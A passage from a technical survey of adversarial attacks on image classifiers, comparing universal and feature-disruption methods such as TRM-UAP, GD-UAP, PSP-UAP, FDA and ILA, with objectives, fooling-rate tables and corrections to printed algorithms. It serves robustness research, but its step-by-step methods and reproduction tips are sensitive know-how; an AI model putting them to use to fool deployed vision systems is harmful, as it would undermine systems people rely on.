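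*Truncated Ratio Maximization UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the page that accompanies the paper's code, gives an example command for VGG-16 with a positive rate of 0.8 and a negative rate of 0.7. The truncation rates in the paper are 0.2 and 0.3, so the code's rates appear to be the fractions kept. A user who entered the paper's values in the code would probably keep only the first three or four layers of VGG-16.

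### What the sweep of truncation rates tested

Liu and colleagues varied both rates in steps of 10% on all five networks and measured the fooling rate for each combination. A truncated objective gave the best result, outperforming the full set of layers. The strongest truncation worked best on the deeper networks. The AlexNet results are not very informative because the network has only five layers, so many of the steps give the same setting.

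They conclude that attacks on shallow layers transfer better between networks. The sweep cannot support this, because it covered only white-box tests, where the attack is tested on the same network used to compute the perturbation. Leaving out deep layers helped in these tests. That result does not follow from the argument about generic features, because deep features specific to a network should be good targets when the attack only has to work on that network.

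There are two possible explanations, neither of which involves transfer. The deep terms may compete with the shallow ones for the same limited perturbation δ. In a residual network, successive blocks may also pass on much the same signal, so the deep terms add little new information.

The black-box results follow the expected order. TRM-UAP's perturbations changed an average of 69.6% of the labels on the other four networks when computed on GoogLeNet, 65.4% on ResNet-152, 63.1% on VGG-16, 57.4% on VGG-19 and 44.3% on AlexNet. The two networks with the most truncation of the positive term come first, but the networks also differ in many other ways, so the order is weak evidence.

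### The first 80% and the last 20% of VGG-16

Liu and colleagues also computed one perturbation from the first 80% of VGG-16's convolution layers and another from the last 20%. They then compared the label the network gives to δ alone with the labels it gives to attacked images.

The network labelled the shallow-layer perturbation δ "theater curtain" when shown it alone, and this was also the most common label among images attacked with it. It labelled the deep-layer perturbation alone "obelisk", but the most common label among the attacked images was "brass". Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the perturbation dominates the image when it comes from shallow layers but not when it comes from deep ones.

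Their lists of the ten leading labels give a less clear picture. With the deep layers, five labels, including obelisk and brass, appear both among the ten highest scores for δ and among the ten most common predictions for attacked images. Only three do with the shallow layers. The shallow perturbation had a more concentrated effect, as its top label covered about twice as many images, but the deep perturbation still influenced which labels the images received.

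The comparison gives no fooling rates for either perturbation. An attack that spreads images over many wrong labels can fool a network as often as one that sends them all to the same label. One set of layers also has about ten layers, while the other has three. Comparing the first three layers with the last three would separate the effect of depth from that of the number of layers.

### Using only the first layer

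*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020) takes the argument for shallow layers to its limit by using only the first. It compares the average feature maps of VGG-16 with those of three other networks, using a structural similarity index where 1 means identical. In the first layer, the index was 0.94 for VGG-19, 0.58 for ResNet-18 and 0.57 for ResNet-152. By the sixth layer, it had fallen to 0.60 for VGG-19 and to about zero for both ResNets. A disturbance in the first layer should therefore be most likely to carry over to another network.

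Their attack trains a generator, a separate network that produces the perturbation, using 10,000 labelled ImageNet training images. It is therefore not data-free. The objective combines cross-entropy with the response of the first layer:

J(δ) = α · J_out(δ) + (1 − α) · log ‖A₁(x + δ)‖₂

A₁ is the average of the first layer's feature maps after the ReLU, and α sets the balance. They tried several values in white-box tests:

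| α | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first layer only) | 8.5% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.7 | 95.2% | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| 1 (cross-entropy only) | 92.9% | 71.9% | 88.9% | 85.3% | 84.7% |

The first-layer term alone did no better than random noise, so a strong response in the first layer is clearly not enough. Layer choice may not be the only reason. The singular-vector attack did far better on ResNet-50 using only the first convolution, but it maximises the disturbance instead of the response. Averaging the feature maps before taking the norm may also matter, because it removes information about how a disturbance varies between channels.

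Adding the first-layer term to cross-entropy raised the average rate by 6.6 points, but most of that came from VGG-19, where the rate rose by 22 points. The gain on the other three networks averaged 1.4 points. The VGG-19 rate for cross-entropy alone is a single low value, and if it came from an unlucky training run, that would explain much of the difference.

These tests were also white-box, although the argument for the first layer is about transfer. The closest black-box comparison is with GAP, the earlier generator method that Hashemi and colleagues built on. Their version transferred better in all four pairs of networks they compared, by 6 to 16 points. It was also 8 to 14 points stronger in white-box tests, so a stronger perturbation probably explains some of the improvement in transfer. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, their version reached 36.3%, well below the 63.4% of the output-based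 attack of 2016.

Other researchers place the features that networks share in deeper layers. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* treats the intermediate features of convolutional networks as shared across architectures, datasets and tasks, and trains a generator to disturb them. Early features may be the most similar across networks, but a disturbance that starts there has to persist through many more layers to reach the class scores.

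### The layers used by PSP-UAP

PSP-UAP also keeps only the first part of each network, and its settings show how much the best depth can change with the rest of the attack. Its objective has no negative term, so Lee and colleagues needed only one ratio per network. They followed TRM-UAP's search procedure, with their own artificial inputs but without the image transformations and sample weights of the final method:

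| Network | Share of convolution layers used by PSP-UAP | Share in TRM-UAP's positive term |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 80% |
| VGG-19 | 100% | 80% |
| ResNet-152 | 65% | 30% |
| GoogLeNet | 55% | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | 70% | not given |
| DenseNet-121 | 90% | not given |
| MobileNet-v3-Large | 90% | not given |
| Inception-v3 | 20% | not given |

On ResNet-152, PSP-UAP uses more than twice as many layers as TRM-UAP's positive term, and on the VGG networks it uses every layer. The best depth for a network therefore depends on the attack. It also varies within a design family. GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 both consist largely of inception blocks, but their ratios are 55% and 20%.

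The VGG results also show that using deep layers need not prevent transfer. On VGG-16, PSP-UAP uses all 13 convolution layers, whereas TRM-UAP leaves out the deepest. PSP-UAP's perturbations changed an average of 70.5% of the labels on the other four networks in the standard set, compared with 63.1% for TRM-UAP's. For perturbations computed from VGG-19, the figures were 67.4% and 57.4%. PSP-UAP has several other advantages over TRM-UAP, so these results don't show that the extra layers improved transfer.

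An objective that includes shallow layers may be more sensitive to transformations of the artificial inputs. Lee and colleagues found that rotating, rescaling or shuffling these inputs sometimes lowered white-box fooling rates. They suggest that this happens because the transformations affect shallow features more than deep ones.

### Tuning on the network under test

A layer choice is less convincing when researchers make it by trying many settings on the same network whose results they report. If TRM-UAP's sweep used ten values for each rate, it compared up to 100 combinations per network. Its white-box results then come from the best of many attempts, while GD-UAP's come from only one because it has no truncation rate. Some of the apparent benefit of truncation therefore comes from having two more settings to tune.

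Reusing the test images is a smaller problem. Liu and colleagues do not say which images they used for the sweep, but they report their main results on the ImageNet validation set. With 50,000 images and a fooling rate of 80%, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so choosing the best of 100 settings on those images would inflate the result very little. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the search could easily pick the wrong setting.

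Lee and colleagues say they chose all their settings on ImageNet's training set, which keeps the test images separate. They also searched for the best truncation rates for TRM-UAP on the four additional networks, which makes that comparison fairer. But although δ is computed without data, the ratio that determines which layers are used is selected by its fooling rate on ImageNet images, which come from the network's training distribution. An attacker without such images would have to fix the ratio in advance or select it using unrelated photographs, which GD-UAP uses to decide when to stop.

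In black-box tests, the attacker can legitimately tune on the surrogate, which they have full access to, but not on the targets. However, a ratio chosen on the surrogate may not be the best one for transfer, and a white-box search would not show this.

The best check would be to choose one share of layers using some networks and test it on others. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test for the temperature, which affects how their method weights its artificial samples. Using the same temperature for all nine surrogate networks lowered the average fooling rate by at most 2.4 points. They report no such test for the share of layers, even though its best value ranged from 20% to 100%.

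## Optimising the perturbation without training images

After choosing the layers and the rule for combining them, the attacker searches for a δ that scores highly on the objective. The published methods use nearly the same optimisation loop and differ mainly in what they feed the network alongside δ. On some networks, that choice changes the fooling rate by more than 30 percentage points.

### The loop

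All the methods start with a random δ, update it by gradient steps and clip it. The network receives δ either alone or added to a stand-in image. Every few hundred steps, they also add δ to a set of photographs and measure the fooling rate, stopping when it no longer improves.

Mopuri and Garg also tried starting Fast Feature Fool from a perturbation already optimised for VGG-F, a shallow network, instead of from a random one. This raised the fooling rates on GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 by a little over two percentage points each.

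GD-UAP and TRM-UAP handle the periodic check differently. GD-UAP is meant to stop when the latest fooling rate falls below all the recent ones, and it returns the best δ among those recent checks. The printed algorithm has this condition backwards, so it would continue only while the rate was falling. TRM-UAP counts the checks that fail to produce a new best rate and stops when the count reaches a fixed limit, or after 10,000 steps. Its printed algorithm then returns the last δ, whose fooling rate may be well below the best one found, so anyone reproducing the attack would do better to save the best δ.

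### Saturation

A value of δ saturates when it reaches the limit of 10 and the gradient keeps pushing it upwards. The next step moves it to 10.1 and clipping returns it to 10, so the update has no effect. Saturation happens quickly. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, a value whose gradient stays steady moves by about 0.1 per step, so it takes about 100 steps to get from 0 to the limit and about 200 to cross the whole range from −10 to 10.

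Fast Feature Fool remedies this by rescaling δ to between −5 and 5 every 300 steps and then continuing the optimisation. Halving every value preserves the pattern, because signs and relative sizes stay the same, but gives all the values room to grow again. Values that need to change sign also have less far to go. Mopuri and Garg chose the interval by trial and do not report fooling rates for other intervals.

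A fixed interval of 300 steps between halvings is too long at some points in the run and too short at others. A value with a steady gradient returns from 5 to 10 in about 50 steps, then stays at the limit for the other 250. Mopuri and colleagues warn that later in the run, δ may not have filled its range again after 300 steps, and that halving it then does harm.

GD-UAP therefore measures saturation directly. After each step, it computes p, the share of values at the limit, and halves δ if p has grown by less than 0.00001 since the previous step. For an image with 150,528 values, that threshold is about 1.5 values, so it halves δ when the number of values at the limit grows by fewer than two in a step.

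Taken literally, this rule would ruin the perturbation. After a halving, no value is at the limit, and none can reach it for about 50 steps. The share p therefore stays at zero and its growth is below the threshold, so the rule halves δ again at every step. A working program needs a further condition that the printed algorithm lacks, such as a minimum share of values at the limit.

The timing of the fooling-rate check also depends on saturation, because a δ that has just been halved will change fewer labels. GD-UAP checks every 200 steps if δ has crossed the saturation threshold, and every 400 steps otherwise.

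### Computing times

Mopuri and Garg timed Fast Feature Fool against the output-based attack of 2016 on the same TITAN-X graphics card:

| Network | Fast Feature Fool | Output-based attack, 10,000 images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 69 s | 3,507 s | 50 |
| CaffeNet | 54 s | 3,947 s | 73 |
| GoogLeNet | 128 s | 13,781 s | 108 |

The hardware dates from 2017 or earlier, so the ratios between running times are more useful than the times in seconds. The ratios are little evidence that activation objectives are themselves faster, because the output-based attack searches for a separate correction for every photograph it has not yet fooled, whereas Fast Feature Fool passes a single input through the network at each step. Cosine-UAP, a later attack that uses class scores, needed only about a minute.

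Newer activation attacks save less computation. PSP-UAP uses ten samples per step, so a full run of 10,000 steps takes 100,000 forward and backward passes, plus at least one more forward pass per sample to compute the sample weights.

### A faint pattern on a blank background

An attack that optimises δ alone does not account for the photographs δ will be added to, whose pixel values range from 0 to 255. Mopuri and colleagues describe the photograph's signal as an order of magnitude stronger than δ and consider it very hard to find an effective δ without accounting for this difference.

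GD-UAP adds δ to random noise with a range of values like a photograph's. The noise is Gaussian, with the same mean as the training data and a spread that puts 99.9% of the values between 0 and 255. For a mean of 127.5, halfway through that range, the standard deviation is about 39, nearly four times the largest value allowed in δ. The program generates one noise image at twice the input size and takes random crops from it, blurring or rotating some of them.

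GD-UAP can also take photographs from the network's training set. The objective stays the same, and the photographs serve only as backgrounds, without labels. The fooling rates rise at each stage:

| Network | δ alone | With noise | With training photographs | Share of the total gain reached with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% | 32% |
| VGG-16 | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% | 55% |
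| VGG-19 | 40.68% | 64.67% | 75.51% | 69% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78% | 37.3% | 66.68% | 20% |

The noise has the same mean and range as the photographs, so any further gain from the photographs must come from their content, such as edges, textures and areas of even colour. The range of values accounts for more than half of the gain on the VGG networks but only a fifth on ResNet-152, where the attack leaves most labels unchanged without photographs.

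Improving on the noise result may not take many photographs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2019), the supplement to the PD-UA paper, includes runs of GD-UAP with only 49 training images. GD-UAP reached 72.8% on VGG-16, about two thirds of the way from the noise result to the result with photographs in the table. On VGG-19 it reached 67.6%, three points above the noise result. Another group did these runs, so some of the difference may come from the implementation.

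The content of the photographs can also weaken the attack. When Mopuri and colleagues attacked a VGG-based segmentation network called DL-VGG, its own training photographs gave a generalised fooling rate of 44.8%, compared with 55.9% for δ alone and 59.0% with noise. The category "background" covers 65.4% of the pixels in these photographs, so the optimisation concentrated mostly on background. A selection of 2,833 photographs, each less than half background, raised the rate to 66.7%. This network is a clear exception to Mopuri and colleagues' claim that fooling improves monotonically as the attack gets more information about the data.

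### Synthetic photographs from the network itself

An attacker without photographs can try to recover similar images from the surrogate network. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) computes "class impressions", artificial images that the network assigns to a chosen class, and uses them to train a generator of perturbations. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, this method reaches 71.6% on VGG-16 and 60.7% on ResNet-152. Both figures lie between GD-UAP's results with noise and its results with photographs, but the two methods differ in more than the images they use.

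Liu and colleagues point out that generating class impressions takes more computation as the number of classes grows. Lee and colleagues argue that class impressions also fit the surrogate too closely, which makes the perturbations transfer less well.

### TRM-UAP's noise and jigsaw pictures

TRM-UAP uses only artificial backgrounds but makes them more complex during the optimisation. The backgrounds are Gaussian noise and the jigsaw pictures that Zhang and colleagues used for Cosine-UAP, with a filter to smooth the edges between the jigsaw pieces. According to Liu and colleagues, the optimisation has trouble converging if it starts with complex pictures, so they use curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples first.

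*Supplementary Material for “TRM-UAP”* gives the schedule. At step t, the standard deviation of the noise and the frequency of the jigsaw pattern are

σ(t) = σ₀ + γ · ⌊t/t₀⌋

F(t) = F₀ + γ′ · ⌊t/t₀′⌋

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Suppose σ₀ is 10, γ is 20 and t₀ is 1,000. The standard deviation is then 10 for the first 1,000 steps, 30 for the next 1,000, and 110 after 5,000.

The sample pictures in the supplement cover the same range of standard deviations, from 10 to 110, and frequencies from 1 to 20. At a standard deviation of 10, the background is almost flat, so the early steps resemble optimising δ on a plain grey picture. At 110, about a quarter of the values would fall outside 0 to 255 unless the program clips them. The noise in the late steps is therefore much rougher than GD-UAP's, which stays almost entirely within the range of real images.

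It is hard to tell how much the curriculum helps, because Liu and colleagues do not report a run without it, or one with noise or jigsaw pictures alone. The backgrounds could also explain part of the large gain on VGG-16 when Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP with a setup matched to TRM-UAP's, but they do not say which parts of the setup they matched.

The schedule's values differ between surrogates, and neither the paper nor the supplement lists them. Liu and colleagues report on the code's page that they updated the curriculum in February 2024 and revised its parameters that April to help others reproduce their results. Earlier copies of the code may give different fooling rates.

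Stand-in pictures also work with different objectives. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses Gaussian noise or jigsaw pictures to compute a universal perturbation that protects photographs from editing by image generators. Real photographs can make the protection stronger and more consistent, much as they do for GD-UAP.

### PSP-UAP's crops of the perturbation

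Lee and colleagues take their backgrounds from δ itself. They noticed that the network responds to an unfinished perturbation as if it were an image containing several objects. One perturbation computed on DenseNet-121 was classified as "safe" as a whole, but parts of it were classified as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They call such content pseudo-semantic. It has no meaning to a person, but it activates the features the network uses to recognise objects.

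Each step of PSP-UAP goes as follows:

1. Draw a noise picture z and add the current perturbation, giving z + δ.
2. Cut ten random regions out of this sum and enlarge each to full size. These are the samples x₁ to x₁₀.
3. Choose a transformation T for each sample: a small rotation, a scaling by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of its four quarters.
4. Compute the class probabilities for T(xₙ) and T(xₙ + δ), and give the sample a weight wₙ that is larger when the two are more alike.
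5. Compute the log-product objective on T(xₙ + δ) for all ten samples, take a gradient step on δ, and clip.

The perturbation thus appears twice in each input, once as an enlarged fragment in the background and once at full size on top. The backgrounds change as δ changes. Lee and colleagues observe that the patterns are most varied early in the run, and they expect the crops to be most useful then.

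The weight in step 4 is the inverse of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

wₙ = 1 / D(Pₙ ‖ Qₙ)

Pₙ contains the class probabilities without δ, and Qₙ contains those with δ. If δ hardly changes the output for one sample (D = 0.1) but changes it a lot for another (D = 2), the weights are 10 and 0.5. The optimisation should then concentrate on the first sample, on which δ has not yet fooled the network. The program divides the class scores by a temperature before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

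### What each part of PSP-UAP contributes

Lee and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-152 with different parts of the method switched on, and tested them on the five standard networks. Crops gave higher fooling rates than plain noise. Reweighting and transformations each improved on crops alone, and combining them gave the best overall result. Every version used ten inputs per step, so the gains do not come from using more samples.

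The pattern was broadly the same for eight other surrogates, except that the crops made less difference on AlexNet, and adding only the reweighting for VGG-19 and Inception-v3 lowered the rates on several target networks. Transformations improved transfer more than white-box results.

Lee and colleagues' most informative test added the transformations to two older methods, GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. The average fooling rate fell when the background was plain noise but rose for both methods when it was crops of δ. They conclude that transformations need semantic content to work on.

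The drop with noise may have a simpler explanation. Shuffling the quarters of a noise picture gives another noise picture of the same kind, so the transformation adds no variety to the background. But in PSP-UAP's formula the transformation also applies to δ, which then has to produce strong responses even when cut up or tilted. If the same holds for the older methods in this test, the transformation puts this extra demand on δ without any benefit. GD-UAP had already rotated and blurred its noise, but apparently before adding δ, which would have avoided the problem.

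The experiments also don't show whether the crops help because of the content of δ. Enlarging a crop turns fine noise into coarse blotches, and that alone could help. Cosine-UAP, for instance, did much better with jigsaw pictures, which have large smooth areas, than with Gaussian noise. The experiments lack a control that uses enlarged crops of noise without δ. If these worked as well as PSP-UAP's crops, the gain would come from the coarser texture rather than from anything the network recognises in δ.

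The settings for the transformations and the number of samples matter less. Lee and colleagues found stable results across most of the values they tried, apart from extreme scaling such as a factor of 8. On the ImageNet validation set, one sample per step was enough to beat the other data-free attacks.

### The weight inside the logarithm

The printed loss of PSP-UAP does not do what Lee and colleagues describe, because the sample weight stands inside the logarithm. For one sample n and one layer i with response rᵢ, the loss contains the term

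−log(wₙ · rᵢ) = −log wₙ − log rᵢ

With a fixed weight the first part has no gradient, so every sample counts equally.

Letting the gradient pass through the weight makes the attack worse, because the optimisation would look for a δ that changes the network's output less. Since wₙ is 1/D, the first part equals log D, and minimising the loss would make D smaller.

The released program probably applies the weights in some way that the formula does not show. The temperature influences δ only through the weights, so if they had no gradient, changing the temperature would make no difference beyond chance. In the published results, however, raising the temperature from 4 to 5 for perturbations computed on VGG-16 increased the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 58.5% to 64.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over five runs at the higher temperature. Still, 6 points is a surprisingly large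 effect for such a small change in temperature.

The printed algorithm has two more errors. It adds the gradient of a loss that the method is supposed to minimise, which would weaken the activations. It also halves δ when the saturation rate is above the threshold, although Lee and colleagues say they follow TRM-UAP, which halves δ when the rate is below the threshold. A new implementation should follow the code and check that the activations rise during the run.

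### How data-free the attacks are

No photograph enters the gradient in any of the data-free versions. Photographs and facts about the training data still come in at other points:

| Method | Input during the computation | Deciding when to stop | Choosing the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | δ alone | the loss, or 1,000 held-out images | rescaling interval found by trial |
| GD-UAP | δ alone, or noise with the training data's mean | 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset | the same settings for every task |
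| TRM-UAP | noise and jigsaw pictures | a surrogate dataset | separately for each network |
| PSP-UAP | noise and crops of δ | a fooling-rate test | ImageNet training photographs |

The stopping check uses very little information from the photographs. With a check every 200 steps, a run of 10,000 steps produces 50 versions of δ, and the photographs only help to pick one of them. GD-UAP uses unrelated pictures even for this, and does the same on its other tasks, using ImageNet for segmentation networks and Places-205 for depth estimation. Mopuri and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an attacker has 1,000 unrelated images.

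Fast Feature Fool can also stop when its loss levels off, a rule that requires no images. Mopuri and Garg do not compare the two stopping rules. A comparison would be useful because the loss can keep improving after the fooling rate has peaked, which only a check on photographs would reveal.

Choosing settings on ImageNet departs further from working without training images. For PSP-UAP, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet training photographs, but only to set the transformations and the number of samples. An attacker without these photographs could copy the published values for a well-known network, but would have to guess them for a new one. For TRM-UAP, the example command on the code page names ImageNet as the validation dataset, but it is unclear whether the stopping check uses it or only the final test does.

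This hardly matters for a robustness test, since whoever tests a network usually has suitable photographs, and better settings make the test stricter. It does matter for claims about what an outsider could do. Even the strictest data-free version requires the complete weights of a surrogate network, which were learned from the training photographs. Class impressions show that an attacker can recover recognisable classes from those weights. A "data-free" attacker therefore needs no images, but the perturbation still depends on the training data.

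## Disturbing the features of one known image

The universal attacks covered so far have to work on unseen images. An attacker who already has the image can run it through the surrogate and record the activations, often called features, in every hidden layer. The attack can then push these activations away from their recorded values instead of making a layer respond strongly.

### Large activations and large displacements

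The displacement of layer k is the change in its activations, which the singular-vector attack also tries to maximise:

dₖ(δ) = aₖ(x + δ) − aₖ(x)

Suppose two units respond to the clean image with activations of 3 and 4. Three possible attacks then score as follows:

| Activations with δ | L2 norm of the activations | L2 norm of the displacement |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 5 |
| (8, 0) | 8 | 6.4 |
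| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |

An activation objective prefers (6, 8), whereas a displacement objective prefers (8, 0) and gives doubling both activations the same score as silencing them.

The two goals come closer together when the response is very large, because of the triangle inequality:

‖dₖ(δ)‖₂ ≥ ‖aₖ(x + δ)‖₂ − ‖aₖ(x)‖₂

If the response grows to ten times its clean size, the displacement must be at least nine times that size. The reverse doesn't hold.

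An attack that maximises only the distance needs a random start or some other initial perturbation, because at δ = 0 the displacement and the gradient of its squared length are both zero.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* trains a generator to maximise the squared distance between the clean and perturbed image's features at one middle layer. The generator produces a separate perturbation for each image. With the usual perturbation limit of 10, its black-box fooling rate averaged 86.8% over five surrogates, compared with 73.5% for GAP and 76.5% for CDA, two generators trained on output losses. The paper used the same generator architectures as the earlier work, so the objective probably explains much of the gap.

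### Pulling features towards a guide image

An attacker can also choose where the features should go. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this four years before the attacks described below. They take a second photograph, the guide, and look for a δ that minimises

‖aₖ(x + δ) − aₖ(x_guide)‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ < 10

A photograph can thus keep its appearance while its features come to resemble those of an unrelated picture.

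The objective does not include labels, but changing an image's features also changes the label the network predicts. Sabour and colleagues attacked the second fully connected layer of CaffeNet with 100 random pairs of photographs. The network never gave the attacked image its original label, and gave it the guide's label 95% of the time. The attacked images were less effective on other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average, usually not as the guide's class.

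The altered features also looked ordinary. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs tested, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of other images. A defence that detects unusual activations might therefore miss this attack.

### Features to suppress and features to raise

The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA; Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) does not need a guide image. It is based on the idea that some activations support the network's current prediction and others do not, and it aims to lower the first group and raise the second. Two of the three researchers had also worked on GD-UAP.

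Finding out which activations support a prediction is difficult, so FDA uses a simple approximation. At each position in a layer, it averages the clean image's activations over all channels and treats only those above the average as supporting the prediction. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that not every high activation supports the prediction but find the approximation usable.

The groups stay fixed during the attack. If S(δ) contains the current values of the supporting activations in a layer and R(δ) contains the rest, the layer's score is

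L(δ) = log ‖R(δ)‖₂ − log ‖S(δ)‖₂

Take one position with four channels and clean activations of 8, 2, 1 and 1. Their average is 3, so the attack should lower the 8 and raise the other three:

| | Activations | ‖R‖₂ | ‖S‖₂ | Score | Norm of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (8, 2, 1, 1) | 2.45 | 8 | −1.18 | 8.37 |
| Attacked image | (2, 5, 4, 1) | 6.48 | 2 | 1.18 | 6.78 |

The score rises although the total response falls, so this change would be worse under GD-UAP's objective. Doubling all four activations would not change the score. FDA's score therefore measures a shift in the balance between features, and maximising it is slightly different from maximising the displacement.

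FDA combines layers by adding their scores, which gives a sum of logarithms, like the log-product objective. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the sum, so the optimiser must minimise the whole expression.

TRM-UAP's objective is also a ratio of two norms, but a unit changes groups whenever its activation crosses zero. FDA can keep its groups fixed because it starts from a given clean image.

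Like GD-UAP, FDA gets no gradient from inactive units, although these usually belong to the group that it should raise.

The threshold matters a great deal. In *Supplementary for FDA*, Ganeshan and colleagues compare several choices with a limit of 4 and five steps:

| Threshold | Fooling rate, Inception-v3 | Fooling rate, PNASNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average over channels at each position (FDA) | 100% | 99% |
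| Average over the whole layer | 100% | 99% |
| Median at each position | 95% | 100% |
| Median over the whole layer | 85% | 73% |

Averaging separately at each position makes almost no difference to the fooling rate. The whole-layer median may do badly because of the ReLU. If more than half of a layer's activations are zero, the median is also zero, so no activation lies below it for the attack to raise.

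### Which layers FDA uses in Inception-v3

Ganeshan and colleagues write that FDA applies its objective "at each non-linearity in the network". Inception-v3 has 94 convolutions in its main path, each followed by a ReLU, so taken literally, this description gives the objective 94 terms.

The supplement's plots of how far features move at each depth suggest a shorter list of layers. They cover about 18 layers for Inception-v3 and about 50 for ResNet-152. These counts match Inception-v3's five early convolutions, two pooling layers and 11 inception blocks, and ResNet-152's 50 residual blocks. The plots may therefore show block outputs, as in GD-UAP, but the attack could still use more layers than the plots show. Neither the paper nor its supplement names the Inception-v3 layers, so anyone reproducing FDA should take the list from the released code and report it.

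### What an output-loss attack leaves behind

A network can mislabel an image while its hidden layers still represent the image quite well. Ganeshan and colleagues show this with feature inversion, which starts from a layer's activations and searches for an image that produces them. If the recovered image resembles the original photograph, the layer still holds information about that photograph.

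"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" compares images recovered by inverting the features of Mixed_7b, a late inception block in Inception-v3. The image recovered after an attack by projected gradient descent (PGD) on an output loss looked much like the one recovered from the clean photograph. After FDA, the recovered image no longer showed the original content. The same contrast appeared in the last convolution layers of VGG-16, even when PGD pushed the image towards the class the network had considered least likely.

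Inversions are only illustrations, since they cover a few photographs and depend on how the search favours natural-looking images. Measurements over 1,000 images are less uniform. On ResNet-152, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between clean and attacked features at the input to the classification layer was 0.81 for FDA and 0.49 for ordinary PGD. On Inception-v3, the network used in the paper's opening illustration, the distances were closer, at 0.55 and 0.51. With a limit of 16, the least-likely-class version of PGD moved the features slightly further than FDA on two other networks.

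Stronger evidence comes from Show and Tell, a system that captions photographs. It contains a copy of Inception-v3 that its developers trained for two million further steps. Ganeshan and colleagues computed their attacks on the original Inception-v3 and measured caption quality with CIDEr, a score that compares captions with human ones. The score fell from 103.2 to 48.0 with PGD and to 4.9 with FDA. Captions of white noise scored 2.8. The captioner could evidently still use some of the information in PGD's images but almost none in FDA's.

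The retained information also appears in the class scores. Ganeshan and colleagues rank all 1,000 classes before and after the attack and record two positions: where the new label stood before, and where the old label stands afterwards. High numbers on both mean that the network has moved to an unrelated class and abandoned the original one. For ResNet-152 with a limit of 4, the averages over misclassified images were:

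| Attack | Fooling rate | Old rank of the new label | New rank of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

Ordinary PGD had the highest fooling rate of the three, but it usually moved the image to a class that the network had already ranked fairly high.

### Activation against disruption on the same images

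The supplement also includes a version of GD-UAP adapted to attack one image at a time. With a limit of 8 and ten steps, the fooling rates were:

| Network | Image-specific GD-UAP | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.1% | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.6% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.3% | 100% |
| PNASNet | 48.2% | 100% |

This is the most direct test of the two goals. On VGG-16 either goal is enough, but on the networks with branches or shortcuts, knowing which features to lower makes a large difference. GD-UAP normally runs for thousands of steps, so the ten-step budget may have put it at a disadvantage. The table's old ranks for FDA almost exactly match those given elsewhere in the supplement for a version of PGD, so the fooling rates are safer to use than the ranks.

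### FDA on other networks

FDA's advantage is less consistent in black-box tests. With a limit of 16 and ten steps, Ganeshan and colleagues compared it with PGD and with MI-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign method and averages past gradients to keep its direction steadier:

| Surrogate and target | PGD | MI-FGSM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 68.1% | 90% | 90.9% |
| VGG-16 to PNASNet | 65.6% | 88% | 85.3% |
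| ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 | 32.5% | 61% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-152 to PNASNet | 25.7% | 52% | 44.1% |

FDA beats PGD in every pair by 18 points or more. It beats the momentum method only when transferring from VGG-16 to Inception-v3, by about one point, and trails it by three to eight points elsewhere. Ganeshan and colleagues' description of FDA and the momentum method as "on par" overstates FDA's performance when ResNet-152 is the surrogate.

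Thoroughly disrupting every layer of the surrogate evidently does not ensure that a perturbation will disrupt other networks. FDA has no term that favours features shared between networks, and in a deep surrogate many of its terms may concern features specific to that network.

### The Intermediate Level Attack

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) introduce ILA, an attack designed specifically to improve transfer. ILA starts from an adversarial image x′ that another method has computed on the surrogate. Because x′ transfers far better than random noise, they assume that its disturbance has roughly the right direction and that a larger disturbance in that direction would transfer better still.

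The pixels offer little room for a larger disturbance because δ is already close to its limit. Hidden layers have no such limit. ILA therefore picks one layer k and measures two displacements there, one for x′ and one for the new image x″ that it is computing:

d′ = aₖ(x′) − aₖ(x)

d″ = aₖ(x″) − aₖ(x)

It then maximises their dot product, d″ · d′. Since d′ is fixed, this maximises the projection of d″ onto d′.

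Suppose d′ is (3, 4), which has length 5. A new displacement of (6, 8) has the same direction as d′, and its projection onto d′ is 10. A displacement of (12, 5) points in a somewhat different direction but is longer, so its projection is 11.2 and it scores higher under ILA. A displacement of (10, 0) turns so far from d′ that its projection is only 6. Because ILA maximises the dot product, it can favour a displacement that is less aligned with d′ if it is long enough.

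Huang and colleagues describe this as fine-tuning x′, but the printed algorithm starts x″ from the clean image and uses x′ only as a guide. Starting from the clean image causes no difficulty because the dot product, unlike the squared distance, has a nonzero gradient there.

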